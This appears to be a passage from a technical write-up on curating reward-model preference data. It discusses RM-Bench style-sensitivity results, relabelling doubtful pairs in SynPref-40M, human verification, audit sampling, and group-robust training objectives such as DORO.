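Once hard subsets exist, reporting results on them separately takes almost no extra work. Liu and colleagues report accuracies on RM-Bench, a benchmark of sensitivity to style with three levels. In Easy, the better response also has the more elaborate style. In Normal, the styles match, and in Hard, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

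| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, curated pairs | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, plus flipped discarded pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The averages in the first two rows are almost identical, but the Nemotron model does worse than guessing on misleading pairs, while InternLM2 ranks 63% of them correctly. A developer who compares weighted and unweighted training only by their averages could miss a change this large.

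### Relabelling the pairs with the lowest weights

A low weight can also be a reason to look at a pair again. Liu and colleagues did this in a two-stage curation of SynPref-40M, a pool of 40 million pairs from public sources.

1. Over eight rounds, people verified some pairs and language models labelled others, with similar verified pairs in the prompt as examples. This stage covered about 1 million pairs.
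2. For the rest, they used two reward models, one trained on the first stage's language-model labels and the other on the human-verified pairs. If the first gave a pair's existing label a probability above 0.5, they kept the pair without relabelling it. Otherwise, language models decided.

The second stage uses the same signal as the low-loss rule but sends doubtful pairs to a judge instead of deleting them. It misses wrong labels that match the reward model's own bias. For example, if the label wrongly favours the polished warfarin page and the reward model also scores that page higher, the error stays in the data.

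The quality of the second review matters a lot. In an experiment on the first round, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. The table shows the effect of human verification, starting from the same reward model.

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No human curation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
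| Also search engines, code execution and language models as aids | 74.2 |

The annotators worked on different subsets of data in the three conditions. Reward models trained on those subsets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain that way. Checking facts takes time, but it is most useful on misleading pairs, where a quick reader may make the same mistake as the reward model. Annotators should also not see the original label, because people in Wu's experiment seldom noticed a swapped choice.

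Liu and colleagues also trained on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. This raised accuracy by 7 points on RM-Bench's Hard level, as the earlier table shows, and by 0.6 on Easy. If most of the discarded pairs had been valid but misleading, reversing them should have taught the model to prefer style and lowered the Hard score. So most of the discarded labels were probably wrong, though some may have been valid.

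A developer without this budget can relabel a sample. For filter B, experts could check 400 flagged and 400 unflagged pairs. They would find about 122 correct labels among the flagged pairs, about 99 of them on hard pairs, and about 21 hard valid pairs among the unflagged ones. Scaling the two hard valid counts up to the full pool gives an estimate that the filter removes about 60% of the hard valid data. Unlike the four-group test, this audit uses the pool's real errors. In a partial version of this audit, Min and colleagues had people check 100 flagged pairs and 100 random ones, but they did not sort the correct labels by difficulty.

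### Objectives that protect the worst-off group

A developer can also change the training objective to prevent poor performance on any group of pairs. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts DPO to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It adds each example's group to the prompt and reports better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences between groups.

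If the groups are easy, close and misleading pairs, this objective helps at first. A misleading group with a loss of 1.70 gets most of the weight until the model learns it. But if competent judges prefer the better response in close pairs only 60% of the time, the loss on that group can't fall below 0.67. Once the misleading group's loss is below that level, the close pairs remain the worst group, and further training on them achieves little. Similarly, the loss on an easy group with 30% of its labels randomly flipped can't fall below 0.61, so noise also increases a group's weight. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, but estimating that loss takes several votes per pair.

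In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that standard worst-case training performed poorly and was unstable on large real datasets, and that outliers were a direct cause. Their method drops the worst-fitting examples at each training step and applies the worst-case objective to the rest (*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, 2024). It improved both performance and stability.

Dropping the highest-loss pairs brings back the problem with misleading pairs. With a drop rate of 40%, DORO would remove two of the five invented pairs at the start, the mislabelled leap-year pair and the correctly labelled warfarin pair. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and that its filter can fail even on simple tasks, such as estimating an average from contaminated data.

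Experts can define which groups of examples to protect without relying on the loss, but having them sort a whole training pool by difficulty is expensive. The method by Zhang, Oh and colleagues, which minimises the worst of several validation objectives, needs groups only in the validation set. However, label errors have more effect when these groups are small. In a group of 50 misleading validation pairs, a single wrong label with a margin of −3 adds 0.06 to the group's average loss, and the method would adjust the training weights to reduce it.
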